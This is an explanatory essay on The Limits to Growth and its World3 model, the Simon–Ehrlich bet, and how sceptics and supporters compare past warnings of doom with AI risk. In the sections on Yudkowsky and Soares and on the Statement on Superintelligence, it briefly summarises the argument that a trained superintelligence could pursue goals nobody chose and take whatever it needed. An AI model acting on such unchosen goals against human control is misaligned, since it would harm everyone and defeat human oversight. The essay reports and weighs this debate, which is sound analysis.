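# The Limits to Growth as evidence that warnings of doom fail, and what it shows about AI risk

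## What did The Limits to Growth say?

*The Limits to Growth* is a short 1972 book in which Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used a computer model of the world, World3, to study how long population and industry could keep growing on a finite planet. When they let growth continue in the model, it ended in collapse before 2100, whatever technology they added. They found a lasting alternative only when they had population and industry deliberately stop growing. The book has sold more than 10 million copies in 28 languages, according to Dartmouth College Library. Economists attacked it soon after it appeared, and people who distrust predictions of doom have used it ever since as an example of experts getting the future wrong.

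### Where the book came from

In April 1968 Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrial manager with ties to Fiat and Olivetti, brought thirty scientists, economists, industrialists and civil servants from ten countries to a meeting in Rome. The meeting led to the Club of Rome, an informal association that had about seventy members by 1972, none of whom held public office. They all believed that poverty, pollution, inflation, urban sprawl and other problems affect one another so strongly that governments could not deal with them one at a time.

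Jay Forrester, a professor at MIT, had developed "system dynamics", a way of simulating systems whose parts act back on each other, often after a delay. He showed the Club an early global model at a two-week conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 1970. The version he published the next year, in *World Dynamics*, is called World2. The Club then asked MIT for a fuller study, and the Volkswagen Foundation paid for it. Dennis Meadows directed a team of seventeen, which used Forrester's model as a prototype and enlarged it into World3. Four of the team are credited on the book: Meadows, Donella Meadows (who worked on population), Jørgen Randers (pollution) and William Behrens (resources). The team put the equations in a separate technical report rather than in the book.

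### How World3 works

World3 tracks five quantities from 1900 to 2100: population, industrial capital (factories, machines, trucks), food, non-renewable resources and pollution. About a hundred causal links join them. The model is very coarse, with one world population, one resource standing for every metal and fuel, and one class of long-lived pollutants. It has no countries, trade balances, politics or wars.

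Some of the links rest on decent data and some on very little. Meadows and colleagues had almost no global figures for the effect of pollution on how long people live. They guessed that ten times the pollution of 1970 would do almost nothing and a hundred times would do great harm. They then tried other curves, and kept their guess because the overall behaviour of the model hardly changed. They defended their use of poor numbers in general by arguing that the pattern of links determines whether a system grows, levels off or collapses, and that the numbers mostly affect when this happens.

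Exponential growth, which means growth by a constant percentage, drives the model. A quantity growing at *g* per cent a year doubles in roughly 70/*g* years. World population was 3.6 billion in 1970 and growing at 2.1 per cent a year, so it would double in 33 years. Industrial output was growing at 7 per cent a year and would double in ten.

The Limits to Growth looked for a positive feedback loop behind every such curve, meaning a closed chain of causes in which growth leads to more growth. The simplest case is money in a bank. At 7 per cent interest, $100 earns $7 in the first year and $7.49 in the second, because the interest is then paid on $107. Population grows this way because people have children who go on to have children, and industry does because some of what factories make becomes more factories. Negative loops counteract both, since people die and machines wear out, but in 1970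 the positive loops were much stronger.

Another negative loop, through resources, causes most of the decline in the book's best-known scenario. Each unit of industrial output uses up some of the stock of minerals and fuels. As the stock shrinks, extracting the next ton takes more drills, trucks and power, and capital tied up in mining cannot make anything else. The same amount of capital therefore yields fewer usable goods, and less is left to invest, while machines keep wearing out as before.

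Suppose, using invented numbers, that a world has 100 units of capital and makes 30 units of goods a year with it. It reinvests a fifth of those goods, or 6 units, and loses 5 units of capital to wear, so its capital grows. If mining then ties up 30 per cent of the capital, output drops to 21 and investment to 4.2, while 5 units still wear out. Capital now shrinks, even though the world still reinvests a fifth of its output.

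### From delay to collapse

Limits to growth don't by themselves imply a violent end. A population near its limit can slow down and settle just below it, overshoot and fall back, or overshoot and destroy part of what supported it, as deer do when they overgraze their range and the soil washes away. Meadows and colleagues built World3 mainly to learn which of these outcomes the human world would resemble, and they concluded that it depended on delay.

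The Limits to Growth gives everyday examples of these delays. A baby takes about fifteen years to reach childbearing age, so a population can keep growing for as long as seventy years after average fertility falls below replacement. Some carcinogens take up to twenty years to produce symptoms. Factories take years to build, farmland takes years to clear, and capital cannot move overnight from one use to another. Such delays hardly matter unless the system is changing quickly. Industry growing at 7 per cent a year, for example, quadruples in the twenty years a carcinogen can take to produce symptoms. The book compares this to driving blindfolded on a passenger's instructions, where the only safe course is to slow down.

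The standard run is the scenario in which human values and the workings of the world economy continue much as they had for the previous hundred years. It starts from the figures for 1900 and roughly tracks history up to 1970, as population rises from 1.6 to 3.5 billion. In 1970 about 95 per cent of the resource stock is still in the ground. *The Limits to Growth* assumes a generous stock, enough for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. But the rate of use rises, and if it grew by 4 per cent a year, a 250-year supply would last about 60 years.

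In this run, the stock of resources falls steeply after 1970. Mining takes up so much capital that investment can't keep up with wear, and industry collapses. Farming and medicine collapse with it, because by then they depend on industry for fertiliser, pesticides, hospital equipment and above all energy. Population keeps growing for a while because so many young people are already alive. Then the death rate rises because the shortage of materials has led to a lack of food and health care, and population falls.

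The Limits to Growth made a firm claim about the general behaviour of growth, but not about its exact timing. It left the vertical scales off its graphs, deliberately blurred the time axis and said that the exact timing "is not meaningful". It compared this to knowing that a ball thrown upwards will come down without being able to say where or when. Without major change, it said, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest".

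### The other runs

The Limits to Growth anticipates two obvious objections to its standard run, that the assumed resource stock is too low and that the run overlooks what technology can do. It tests both by changing one assumption after another, with most of the new technologies arriving in 1975.

| What the authors changed | What ended growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing (standard run) | Resource depletion |
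| Twice the resource stock | Pollution |
| Twice the stock, and recycling that cuts the need for new resources to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output down to a quarter | Food shortage, once arable land ran out |
| The same, with crop yields doubled | Pollution again |
| Resource and pollution measures, with perfect voluntary birth control in place of higher yields | Food shortage, a decade or two later |
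| All of these measures together | Eroded land, scarce resources and pollution at once, before 2100 |

The fifth row explains the rest. Cutting pollution per unit of output to a quarter is a large gain, but The Limits to Growth assumed that it would happen only once while industry kept doubling. After two doublings, total pollution would be back to its original level. Economists soon asked, fairly, whether real technology arrives in single steps like that. The book called technological optimism "the most common and the most dangerous reaction" to its findings. It still held that recycling, pollution control and contraception would be vital, provided that people also put deliberate checks on growth.

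The remaining runs tested such checks. Holding only population constant did not help, because industry grew faster and used up the resources. Holding both population and capital constant prevented the sharp collapse, but resources still dwindled and output sagged. Only a combination of these limits with other changes produced a lasting balance. In the first stabilised run, births equal deaths from 1975, and investment only replaces worn-out capital from 1990. Resource use and pollution per unit of output fall to a quarter of their 1970 level. People spend more on services and less on goods, farmers protect the soil, and machines last longer. The world ends up with slightly more people than in 1972, a life expectancy of nearly 70 and an average income of about $1,800, three times the world average at the time and half the American average.

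Meadows and colleagues had set births equal to deaths as an experiment, and conceded that nobody could simply order this. A second run instead assumed perfect birth control and that people wanted two children on average. It also stabilised, with more people and lower incomes than the first. They then repeated the second run with every policy delayed from 1975 to 2000. This time it did not stabilise, and food and resources ran short before 2100. During the twenty-five years of delay, the simulated world used about as many resources as it had used in 125 years when the policies started on time.

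### The three conclusions

The authors set out what they took from all this near the front of the book:

1. If the growth trends of the time in population, industrialisation, pollution, food production and resource depletion "continue unchanged", the planet will reach its limits to growth "sometime within the next one hundred years". The most probable result is "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline in both population and industrial capacity".
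2. People can alter these trends and establish an ecological and economic stability that lasts far into the future. They could design it to meet everyone's basic material needs and to give each person an equal chance to fulfil their potential.
3. If people choose the second outcome, their chances of success are greater the sooner they start.

The first conclusion, which made the book famous, is conditional, describes its outcome only as "most probable", and covers a hundred years, ending in 2072. Anyone who wants to count it as a failed or successful prophecy has to account for all three details. It would still be proved wrong if the world kept growing on the old pattern through the whole century, with no decline in sight.

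### The company it keeps

People usually cite three other warnings alongside this one. Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that unchecked population grows exponentially while the food supply grows only linearly. He concluded that misery and vice would keep reducing the population to what the land could feed.

Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed all of humanity was over. He expected hundreds of millions of people to starve in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes governments started.

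The Y2K problem arose because programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many computers would treat the year 2000 as 1900. During the 1990s, engineers and officials warned that banks, power grids and many other systems might fail when the date changed.

The newest warning is about artificial intelligence, and its starkest form is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. They argue that engineers don't write a modern AI system's goals into it line by line, but train it by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well enough, and so can't be sure what goals it has acquired. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, would then pursue goals nobody chose and be able to take whatever it needed. The book concludes that if anyone builds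 one with methods and understanding like today's, everyone on Earth will die. It doesn't say when. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 is shorter and milder, and its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of the field. It lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and loss of control to possible extinction, and calls for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Many who share the worry speak of a serious chance rather than a near certainty. Their common concern is called "AI risk", the possibility that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity, or causes a catastrophe near that scale.

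Malthus, Ehrlich and the MIT team wrote about people, food and materials. The Y2K engineers wrote about a known flaw in existing code, and Yudkowsky and Soares about a machine that nobody has built yet. Sceptics group these warnings together, which leaves open the question of what a failed warning of one kind shows about a warning of a new kind.

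## Who cites the report against AI risk, and how?

Sceptics who argue from failed warnings mostly cite Paul Ehrlich. They cite *The Limits to Growth* less often, but two essays from 2026 discuss it alongside AI. Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about industry and society, published *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* in Palladium in April. He counts the book as one in a hundred-year series of popular predictions that technology was about to destroy civilisation, with AI as the newest. In November, Ben Recht, a computer scientist who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, published *The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026), which compares World3 with *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of an AI catastrophe. In a 2023 manifesto, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put "the limits of growth" and "existential risk" on one list of hostile ideas.

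Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, has attacked *The Limits to Growth* since 1989, when he spent a day at MIT with Jay Forrester and others and then wrote an article called "Dr. Doom" for *Forbes*. In *Reason*'s *After 53 Earth Days, Society Still Hasn't Collapsed* (2022), he counted the book among the work of "reverse Cassandras", who make false prophecies that people believe. Yet Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, left the book out and used four other prophecies, probably because dated predictions like Ehrlich's are easy to quote in a line. *The Limits to Growth* made a conditional statement about the next hundred years, so Bailey had to take his dates for its failure from a table of mineral reserves.

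Other writers list failed warnings without mentioning AI, though it could easily be added. In *The World Was Supposed to End by Now* (PJ Media, March 2026), David Manney goes from Ehrlich through *The Limits to Growth* to climate deadlines. He says the MIT team projected breakdown "within decades", but the team had written of a century.

Many people compared AI risk to past warnings of doom in September 2026. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball recounts how Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Coxon posted that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within days the American opinion site Issues & Insights answered him with an editorial, *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026). A week later the political scientist John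 Mueller followed with *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), which drew its examples from war and terrorism and left out both Ehrlich and the MIT team. The pairing of AI with Ehrlich goes back at least to *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023), from Pessimists Archive, a newsletter that collects old scares about new technology.

| Text | Date | Past warnings it sets beside AI |
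|---|---|---|
| Pessimists Archive | March 2023 | Ehrlich on famine |
| Bailey | June 2023 | Bertrand Russell on nuclear war, Ehrlich on famine, S. Dillon Ripley on the extinction of animal species, Colin Campbell on oil |
| Palladium | April 2026 | Air war, nuclear war, nuclear winter, Ehrlich, *The Limits to Growth*, global warming |
| Issues & Insights | September 2026 | Ehrlich on famine, Jimmy Carter on oil, Greta Thunberg on climate |
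| Mueller | September 2026 | Another world war, nuclear war, the rise of Japan and of China, terrorism |
| Recht | November 2026 | Ehrlich, *The Limits to Growth*, climate activism |

These writers draw different lessons from the old warnings, and several draw more than one.

### That such predictions fail

The Pessimists Archive essay opens with a quotation from Ehrlich, "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come", which a reader in 2023 might have taken for Yudkowsky's. Ehrlich had said it more than fifty years before. World population has since grown from three and a half billion to over eight billion, and the famines he forecast never came. The essay predicts that Yudkowsky will be just as wrong. It ends with a question from Stewart Brand, who once supported Ehrlich, about how many years the world has to go on before someone who predicted its end admits that the reasoning was bad.

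Brand's question is fair to ask anyone who forecasts doom, but the essay cited no failed forecast by Yudkowsky. The closest it came was his remark that children conceived in 2022 have only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, and those children would not turn five until 2027 or 2028. Two years later, Shariatmadari (2025) gave a better example in a review of Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalling that he had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010".

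Pessimists Archive also made an argument that doesn't involve Ehrlich. Yudkowsky had compared people fighting a rogue AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against a top program. Pessimists Archive replied that chess is a bounded game, which a program can practise against itself millions of times, and that the real world allows no such practice. It also blamed Ehrlich's ideas for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, and warned that governments could do comparable damage by holding back AI that could help discover new drugs. Human Progress (2023) reprinted the essay with its description of Ehrlich as "similarly clueless, similarly obstinate". Big Think changed those words to "similarly gloomy" in its version, *Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come* (2023).

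Bailey claimed less, concluding from the four failed prophecies he cited only that fears of AI should be taken with "a grain of salt". He argued mainly about policy. In March 2023 Elon Musk and hundreds of others signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be good. Bailey answered that this demands nearly perfect foresight, which the old prophecies prove people don't have, and that developers should go on learning by trial and error.

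Bailey's examples are uneven, though. Russell told *Playboy* in 1963 that the odds were about three to one against humanity surviving the century, so he gave survival about a one-in-four chance. According to Bailey, Campbell predicted that world oil production would peak around 2022. Bailey called this prediction a failure in mid-2023, but it usually takes longer than that to tell whether production has peaked or only paused.

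The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes the argument most bluntly. Its commentary *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* describes fear of AI as the newest of many panics, none of which proved justified. It notes that the *New Republic* announced an age of famine in 1964 and that an age of obesity came instead. Issues & Insights makes the same joke about Ehrlich. It also quotes President Carter's 1977 warning that the world could use up all its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade, and replies that American reserves alone have since grown by 28 per cent. Carter's warning is a fair substitute for *The Limits to Growth*, which also sets a known reserve against growing use.

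The editorial's quotations are careless. At the top, it says Coxon declared that AI "can" kill everyone by the end of the decade, but his actual post, quoted further down, was about what AI developers believe. Next to this, it attributes to Thunberg a 2018 statement that climate change will wipe out humanity unless people stop using fossil fuels within five years. That statement sets a deadline for giving up fossil fuels but no date for extinction, so humanity's survival past 2023 doesn't refute it.

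In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, the economist Jeffrey Miron argues that catastrophic predictions about new technologies consistently overestimate the harm. Only his last example, the 1960s panic over automation and mass unemployment, is a prediction of catastrophe. The others include a computer executive who saw no reason for anyone to have a computer at home, an astronomer who called the internet overhyped, and a head of Microsoft who thought the iPhone would never sell. These men underestimated how much a technology would change things, which is the mistake that people worried about AI accuse sceptics of making.

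### That the experts are unreliable

Some critics also use failed predictions to discredit the people who made them. Issues & Insights puts "experts" in quotation marks. Pessimists Archive acknowledges that Ehrlich and Yudkowsky associate with academics and claim to be rational, but calls them fearmongers with too much reputation at stake to question themselves.

Ball criticizes the AI industry in particular. According to the summary of Ball (2026), *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. In Prospect, he argues that the public listens to them anyway because technology companies have spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. On his account, a warning that the invention might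 kill everyone adds to the myth, so enthusiasts and alarmists both advertise how powerful the technology is. George Pitcher, a British columnist, makes a cruder version of this argument. In *AI alarmism is all too human*, Pitcher (2026) suspects that industry figures bring up extinction whenever AI drops out of the news, because attention brings investment. He agrees with Donald Trump that the alarm is undue, though he was slightly embarrassed to do so.

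This is a different complaint from the one about Ehrlich, and *The Limits to Growth* gives it little support. The MIT team had no product to sell, and they concluded that industry should stop growing. A commercial motive doesn't fit everyone who warns about AI, either. Ball mentions that Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and Coxon had just given up his job. People like them may still be wrong, and Ball's more basic point still holds, that someone who knows how to build a system doesn't necessarily know what it will do to the world.

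### That people want to hear them

Landau-Taylor is more interested in the audience. He writes in Palladium that the demand for technological apocalypses is much greater than the supply. In his account, some intellectuals point out, usually correctly, that a process would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then present vivid scenarios in which this happens within a decade or two. These scenarios rest on looser assumptions, but careful intellectuals state their caveats, and he names *The Limits to Growth* as an example of this care. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the scenarios without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years, people get tired of waiting and lose interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

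He thinks the intellectuals who worry about AI are still at the stage of adding caveats. *AI 2027*, for example, added a note that 2027 had only been its single most likely year for human-level AI, and that its median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032. Such caveats don't reassure him much because, he observes, scrupulous people who speak only of possible scenarios never have to admit in public that they were wrong.

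Mueller has the same complaint about probabilities. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared that a nuclear world war was inevitable, and his credibility suffered as the years passed without one. Mueller writes that someone who gives AI a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within ten years runs no such risk, because if everyone is still alive by then, the forecaster can claim to have been 90 per cent right. This is true of any single forecast, but less true of someone who makes many, because other people can check whether about a tenth of the events given a 10 per cent chance happen. They can't include extinction itself in that check, but they can include the smaller events that are supposed to lead up to it.

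The sceptics disagree about where the appetite for doom comes from. Pessimists Archive says millions of years of evolution left people prone to see doom where there is none. Recht sees an old religious habit, in which anxious people band together and read their troubles as signs of the end. Landau-Taylor looked for popular fears of this kind during the Industrial Revolution and didn't find them. In the 1860s British intellectuals discussed what would happen when the coal ran out, but the public took almost no notice. He dates the change to the First World War, which shocked people who had believed in steady progress. He treats religious movements separately because they mostly expected a permanent utopia at the end. If he is right about the dates, evolution can't be the whole explanation, because human brains were the same in 1860.

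Both Landau-Taylor and Mueller quote the British politician Stanley Baldwin, who said in the early 1930s that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. This is an awkward example of a failed prophecy, because only the most extreme part of the warning proved false. The war came, and bombers burned cities, as Baldwin and others had feared. Civilisation survived, but about 7 per cent of Europe's people died, according to the estimate in Palladium.

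Mueller adds that each fear replaces the one before, so once fear of terrorism had faded, the alarmists "were left with AI". Similarly, a columnist writes in The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* that new prophets of AI doom are appearing just as the market for climate alarm collapses. An appetite for alarm would explain why false warnings spread so easily, but it would help true ones spread too. Landau-Taylor accepts this and wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits. He thinks the world is surely closer to a technology that could destroy it than it was in 1918.

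### That computer models lend them authority

*The Limits to Growth* matters most to the complaint about computers, because neither Malthus nor Ehrlich had a simulation. Recht says that Ehrlich did some back-of-the-envelope sums about population, and that World3 then added charts and numbers to the same ideas, giving them what he calls "illusory objectivity". He hears the argument again from his neighbours in the San Francisco Bay Area, who tell him that machine intelligence is growing exponentially and that everyone will die if this continues.

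His objection is partly political. Once a question looks technical, only technical people get to answer it, even when the answer affects millions of others. He borrows the phrase "technologies of hubris" from Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the place of science in public life. She uses it for risk assessments and forecasts that promise control over uncertainty by putting numbers on it. He also cites Daniel Sarewitz's argument that more research rarely settles such disputes, because each new result gives both sides more to argue about.

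All this could be true of a good model. Recht makes the same complaint about climate activists, though he has more sympathy for them and says their simulations draw on centuries of evidence. So the complaint doesn't show whether World3 or *AI 2027* is a bad model. Judging that requires examining the models' assumptions, which Recht doesn't do in this essay.

Landau-Taylor writes in Palladium that most readers are dazzled by a graph, and few ask what connects its numbers to the end of the world. He cites a long 2020 analysis by Ajeya Cotra of when "transformative" AI might arrive. To simplify the analysis, Cotra assumed a path that she called "relatively unrealistic". He also cites Katja Grace, who collects researchers' guesses about when machines will surpass people, and he doubts that many guesses are better than a few. He concludes that such exercises have "no value whatsoever" for prediction,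 since bad inputs give bad outputs. That goes too far for World3, the report's model, at least as an answer to Meadows and colleagues. They rested their case more on the links in the model than on its numbers, so a critic has to show that the links are wrong.

Recht also makes a claim that doesn't fit well with the rest of his essay. He argues that the scenarios in *AI 2027* come from conversations with engineers and speeches by technology executives and investors. Because they describe what the companies want to build, and have trillions of dollars to spend on building, he calls them "design documents, not forecasts". He isn't impressed if some of the predictions come true, because the people with the money were working to make that happen.

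World3 differed from this because nobody in 1972 was raising money to bring about a collapse in industrial output. Having that much money behind a design document is a reason to expect that at least part of the design will get built. Recht seems to accept this, since he ends by saying that the technologists' desires "are what should scare us". He distrusts the forecasts but fears the companies, so he gives little support to anyone who argues that AI will turn out harmless because World3 was wrong.

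### The same warnings as a reason for concern

Shariatmadari brought up Malthus and Y2K against Yudkowsky and Soares but did not conclude that their warning was wrong too. He wrote that a person can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial doom-monger "and still be right". He added that readers have every incentive to disbelieve their book.

Some writers find Y2K in particular a useful comparison for AI. In *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, the columnist Peggy Noonan bases a warning on a friend's theory that the century so far has been Y2K in reverse, in which computers failed to cause havoc overnight but have been causing it slowly ever since. Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, recommends remembering Y2K to help think about AI, at a time when people imagining AI's hazards tend to go straight to the most disastrous ones.

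In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that world population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) describes a celebratory conference that researchers held in Vienna to mark the day. The participants laughed at the failed forecast, then discussed superintelligent computers and whether a warning of catastrophe can help to prevent one.

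Matthew Butterick, an American lawyer and programmer, draws the opposite lesson from *The Limits to Growth*. In *The collapse of complex societies*, he writes that people who mock "AI doomers" overlook a serious tradition of thinking about how technological societies fail. He concedes that every prediction of a global apocalypse has been wrong so far. But he distinguishes prophets who simply announce the end from people who argue, step by step, that it follows from particular human decisions and habits. He puts the MIT team (whose book he calls *The Limits of Growth*) in the second group, along with the anthropologist Joseph Tainter.

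Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) examines societies that have already fallen. He argues that a society solves its problems by becoming more complex, with more officials, more specialists and bigger armies. Each addition takes more resources and achieves less than the one before. Eventually the society uses so much just to maintain itself that it has nothing in reserve for a war or a bad harvest, and a shock it would once have survived brings it down. Unlike the MIT team, who had hoped that people would choose to stop growth, Tainter thought that no country could escape by choosing to grow more slowly, because its rivals would then dominate it.

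Butterick wonders whether AI is a new risk or just the form this old one has taken. Rollo (2026), an ally of the limits-to-growth school, has since made a similar connection in *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, which links the danger from AI to the pursuit of endless economic growth. Neither *The Limits to Growth* nor Tainter's book contains an argument about machines that escape human control, so citing them can at most make AI risk seem more respectable. Butterick doesn't press the point very hard. He finishes by suggesting that a piece of software might invent the new and abundant source of energy that Tainter believed was the only way to put off the next collapse.

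## How did Julian Simon's answer to scarcity become an argument for faster AI?

Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland who died in 1998, argued that warnings of scarcity failed because people respond to a shortage by finding more of the scarce thing or a substitute, and that they usually end up better off than before. People who agree with him are often called cornucopians. Simon wrote mainly about metals, food and fuel. His successors applied the idea to technology in general, and since 2022 some investors and engineers have used it to argue that developers should build AI as fast as they can.

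### How a shortage cures itself

Simon described the process in the conclusion to *The Ultimate Resource* (1981, later revised). As population and incomes grow, people want more copper, and its price rises. The higher price gives people a reason to look for new deposits, substitutes, and ways of using less. Most of them will fail, at their own expense, but a few will succeed, and everyone can keep using what they found after the shortage ends. The price therefore ends up lower than it started.

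World3 starts from a fixed stock of resources and subtracts what industry uses. Simon thought this was the wrong way to count resources. People want copper for services such as carrying electricity, he argued, and aluminium can do some of that work. The price of the service is what matters, and it depends on knowledge as much as on geology. Econlib, an online economics library, gives iron as an example. The world's known reserves were 19 billion tons in 1950. Over the next thirty years the world smelted 11 billion tons, yet known reserves in 1980 were 93 billion tons.

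Simon called people the ultimate resource because they supply the knowledge needed to overcome scarcity. He believed that a larger population causes more shortages but also has more people to solve them, and he saw "no meaningful physical limit" to how long this could continue.

Simon qualified his answer. He accepted that shortages are real in the short run and can hurt people. He thought people need economic freedom and secure property, or they have little reason to search for solutions, and that they should pay the full cost of any harm they do to others. He also allowed that "war or some new pollution may do us all in", although he didn't say how his mechanism would deal with either.

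### The bet on five metals

Paul Ehrlich expected population growth to make raw materials scarcer, and in 1980 Simon challenged him to bet on it. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay them the difference if the metals cost more in total after ten years, allowing for inflation, and they would pay him if the metals cost less. All five became cheaper in real terms, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

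The $576 cheque makes the fall in prices look bigger than it was. In Human Progress's *Luck or Insight*, the economists Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy put the real fall at 36 per cent, not 58. The two figures are consistent if the cheque was in 1990 dollars. Consumer prices had risen by roughly 58 per cent, so a $1,000 basket that kept pace with inflation would have cost about $1,580, and $576 is 36 per cent of that.

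Simon also chose a good decade. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill*, replayed the bet from every starting year since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of the time, and that 1980 to 1990 was among his fifteen worst of 99 ten-year periods. Ross Emmett and Jesse Grabowski, in *Better lucky than good* (2022), treated the bet as a financial trade in which Simon sold Ehrlich's metals short, so he would profit if their prices fell. They simulated the trade many times and reached a similar result, which the blog post *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022) quotes. Pooley and Tupy got a different answer because they measured prices in hours of work. Hannah Ritchie, in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), looked at each metal separately and found that each man would have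 won about half the decades.

| Analysis | Method | How often Simon wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | 99 ten-year periods, 1900–2008, adjusted for inflation | 38.4% |
| Emmett and Grabowski | Simulated prices | 37% |
| Pooley and Tupy | 110 ten-year periods, 1900–2019, in hours of blue-collar work | 54.2% |
| Pooley and Tupy | The same, leaving out years when the United States was at war | 69.9% |
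| Ritchie | Each metal in each decade since 1900, adjusted for inflation | About half |

The choice of measure accounts for much of the disagreement. Wages have risen faster than consumer prices since 1900, so a metal whose real price never changed would still take fewer hours of work to buy. Hours of work are a sensible measure of whether workers can afford more metal, which was part of Simon's claim, but a weaker measure of whether metal is getting harder to find. Leaving out the war years is harder to defend. Pooley and Tupy removed 37 of their 110 periods based on a clause in the original contract, which would have voided it if the country had been at war on one particular day in 1990.

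Our World in Data points out that ten years is too short a test, because wars, recessions and speculation can move prices more than scarcity does. Over more than a century, the real prices of the five metals have fluctuated around a fairly steady level, while annual production has grown fortyfold for copper and 250-fold for nickel. This is strong evidence against Ehrlich, but weaker evidence for Simon's further claim that shortages leave prices lower than before, since these prices mostly stayed where they were.

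Ehrlich said that the metals were a minor point. In a reply reprinted in The Daily Omnivore's *Simon–Ehrlich Wager* (2013), he compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says things are going well as he passes the tenth floor. Ehrlich was more worried about the planet's shrinking ability to absorb what people do to it. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon fifteen new bets, including that the world would get warmer, the air would hold more carbon dioxide and fewer species would survive. Simon refused, saying it was as if he had offered to bet on athletes' performances and they wanted to bet on the state of the track.

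Simon would probably have lost the bet with Ehrlich and Schneider. In *Care to Wager Again*, Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak concluded that the measurable trends favoured Ehrlich and Schneider over the first decade. Simon would have won nearly every bet on the direct measures of human welfare that he preferred. According to *Truth Serum*, a post on the economist Bryan Caplan's newsletter, world life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 72.6 in 2018, and people had more food.

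So people went on living longer while several of the things Ehrlich and Schneider listed got worse. Many of those things had no market price. In the 1990s, nobody had to pay more to emit carbon dioxide as it built up in the air, so Simon's mechanism, in which rising prices lead people to find substitutes, could not operate.

### From metals to machines

Simon's ideas reached Silicon Valley through a series of books. In *The Resourceful Earth* (1984), he and the futurist Herman Kahn answered *Global 2000*, a gloomy report to President Carter, by reversing its main forecasts. The Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg set out with his students to prove Simon wrong, decided that Simon was mostly right, and wrote *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001). Matt Ridley's *The Rational Optimist* (2010) attributed human ingenuity to trade, which brings together more ideas than any one person would have.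 In *Superabundance* (2022), Tupy and Pooley extended their measure of prices in hours of work from five metals to hundreds of goods and services.

These authors mostly argued that the world wouldn't run out of resources. James Pethokoukis, an economic policy writer, was more concerned that progress had slowed. His *The Conservative Futurist* (2023) divides people into "Up Wing", who expect fast growth and new technology to solve large problems, and "Down Wing", who accept limits or even welcome them. Crawford similarly writes in *Predictions of resource scarcity have a fundamental flaw* that people should fear stagnation rather than depletion. To people who see stagnation as the danger, anyone who asks for a slowdown looks like part of the problem.

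Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022. Its best-known founders posted as bayeslord and Beff Jezos, who was later revealed to be the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The movement's name plays on effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI. The founders argued more from physics than from economics. They saw life and civilisation as ways that matter organises itself to capture and use more energy, and greater intelligence, in machines if necessary, as a continuation of that process. They said they had no special loyalty to biological life. Simon could hardly have accepted that, since his whole case for growth was that it is good for people.

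Marc Andreessen combined Simon's ideas with effective accelerationism (e/acc). Bradley (2023), in *"The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (Marc Andreessen in the energy debate)*, welcomed him as an heir to "the Julian Simon tradition", and much of his manifesto fits that description. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, measures abundance by falling prices, calls people the ultimate resource, and trusts markets over planners. He thinks the Earth could easily hold 50 billion people.

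On natural resources, however, he starts closer to the MIT team than to Simon. He names three sources of growth: population, natural resources and technology. Populations in developed countries are shrinking, he says, and the use of natural resources "has sharp limits, both real and political". That leaves technology as the only source that can last. Later he says he wants everyone to use as much energy as people in rich countries do now, and then a thousand times more. He believes technology can make this possible within the limits by producing more and more with fewer and fewer resources.

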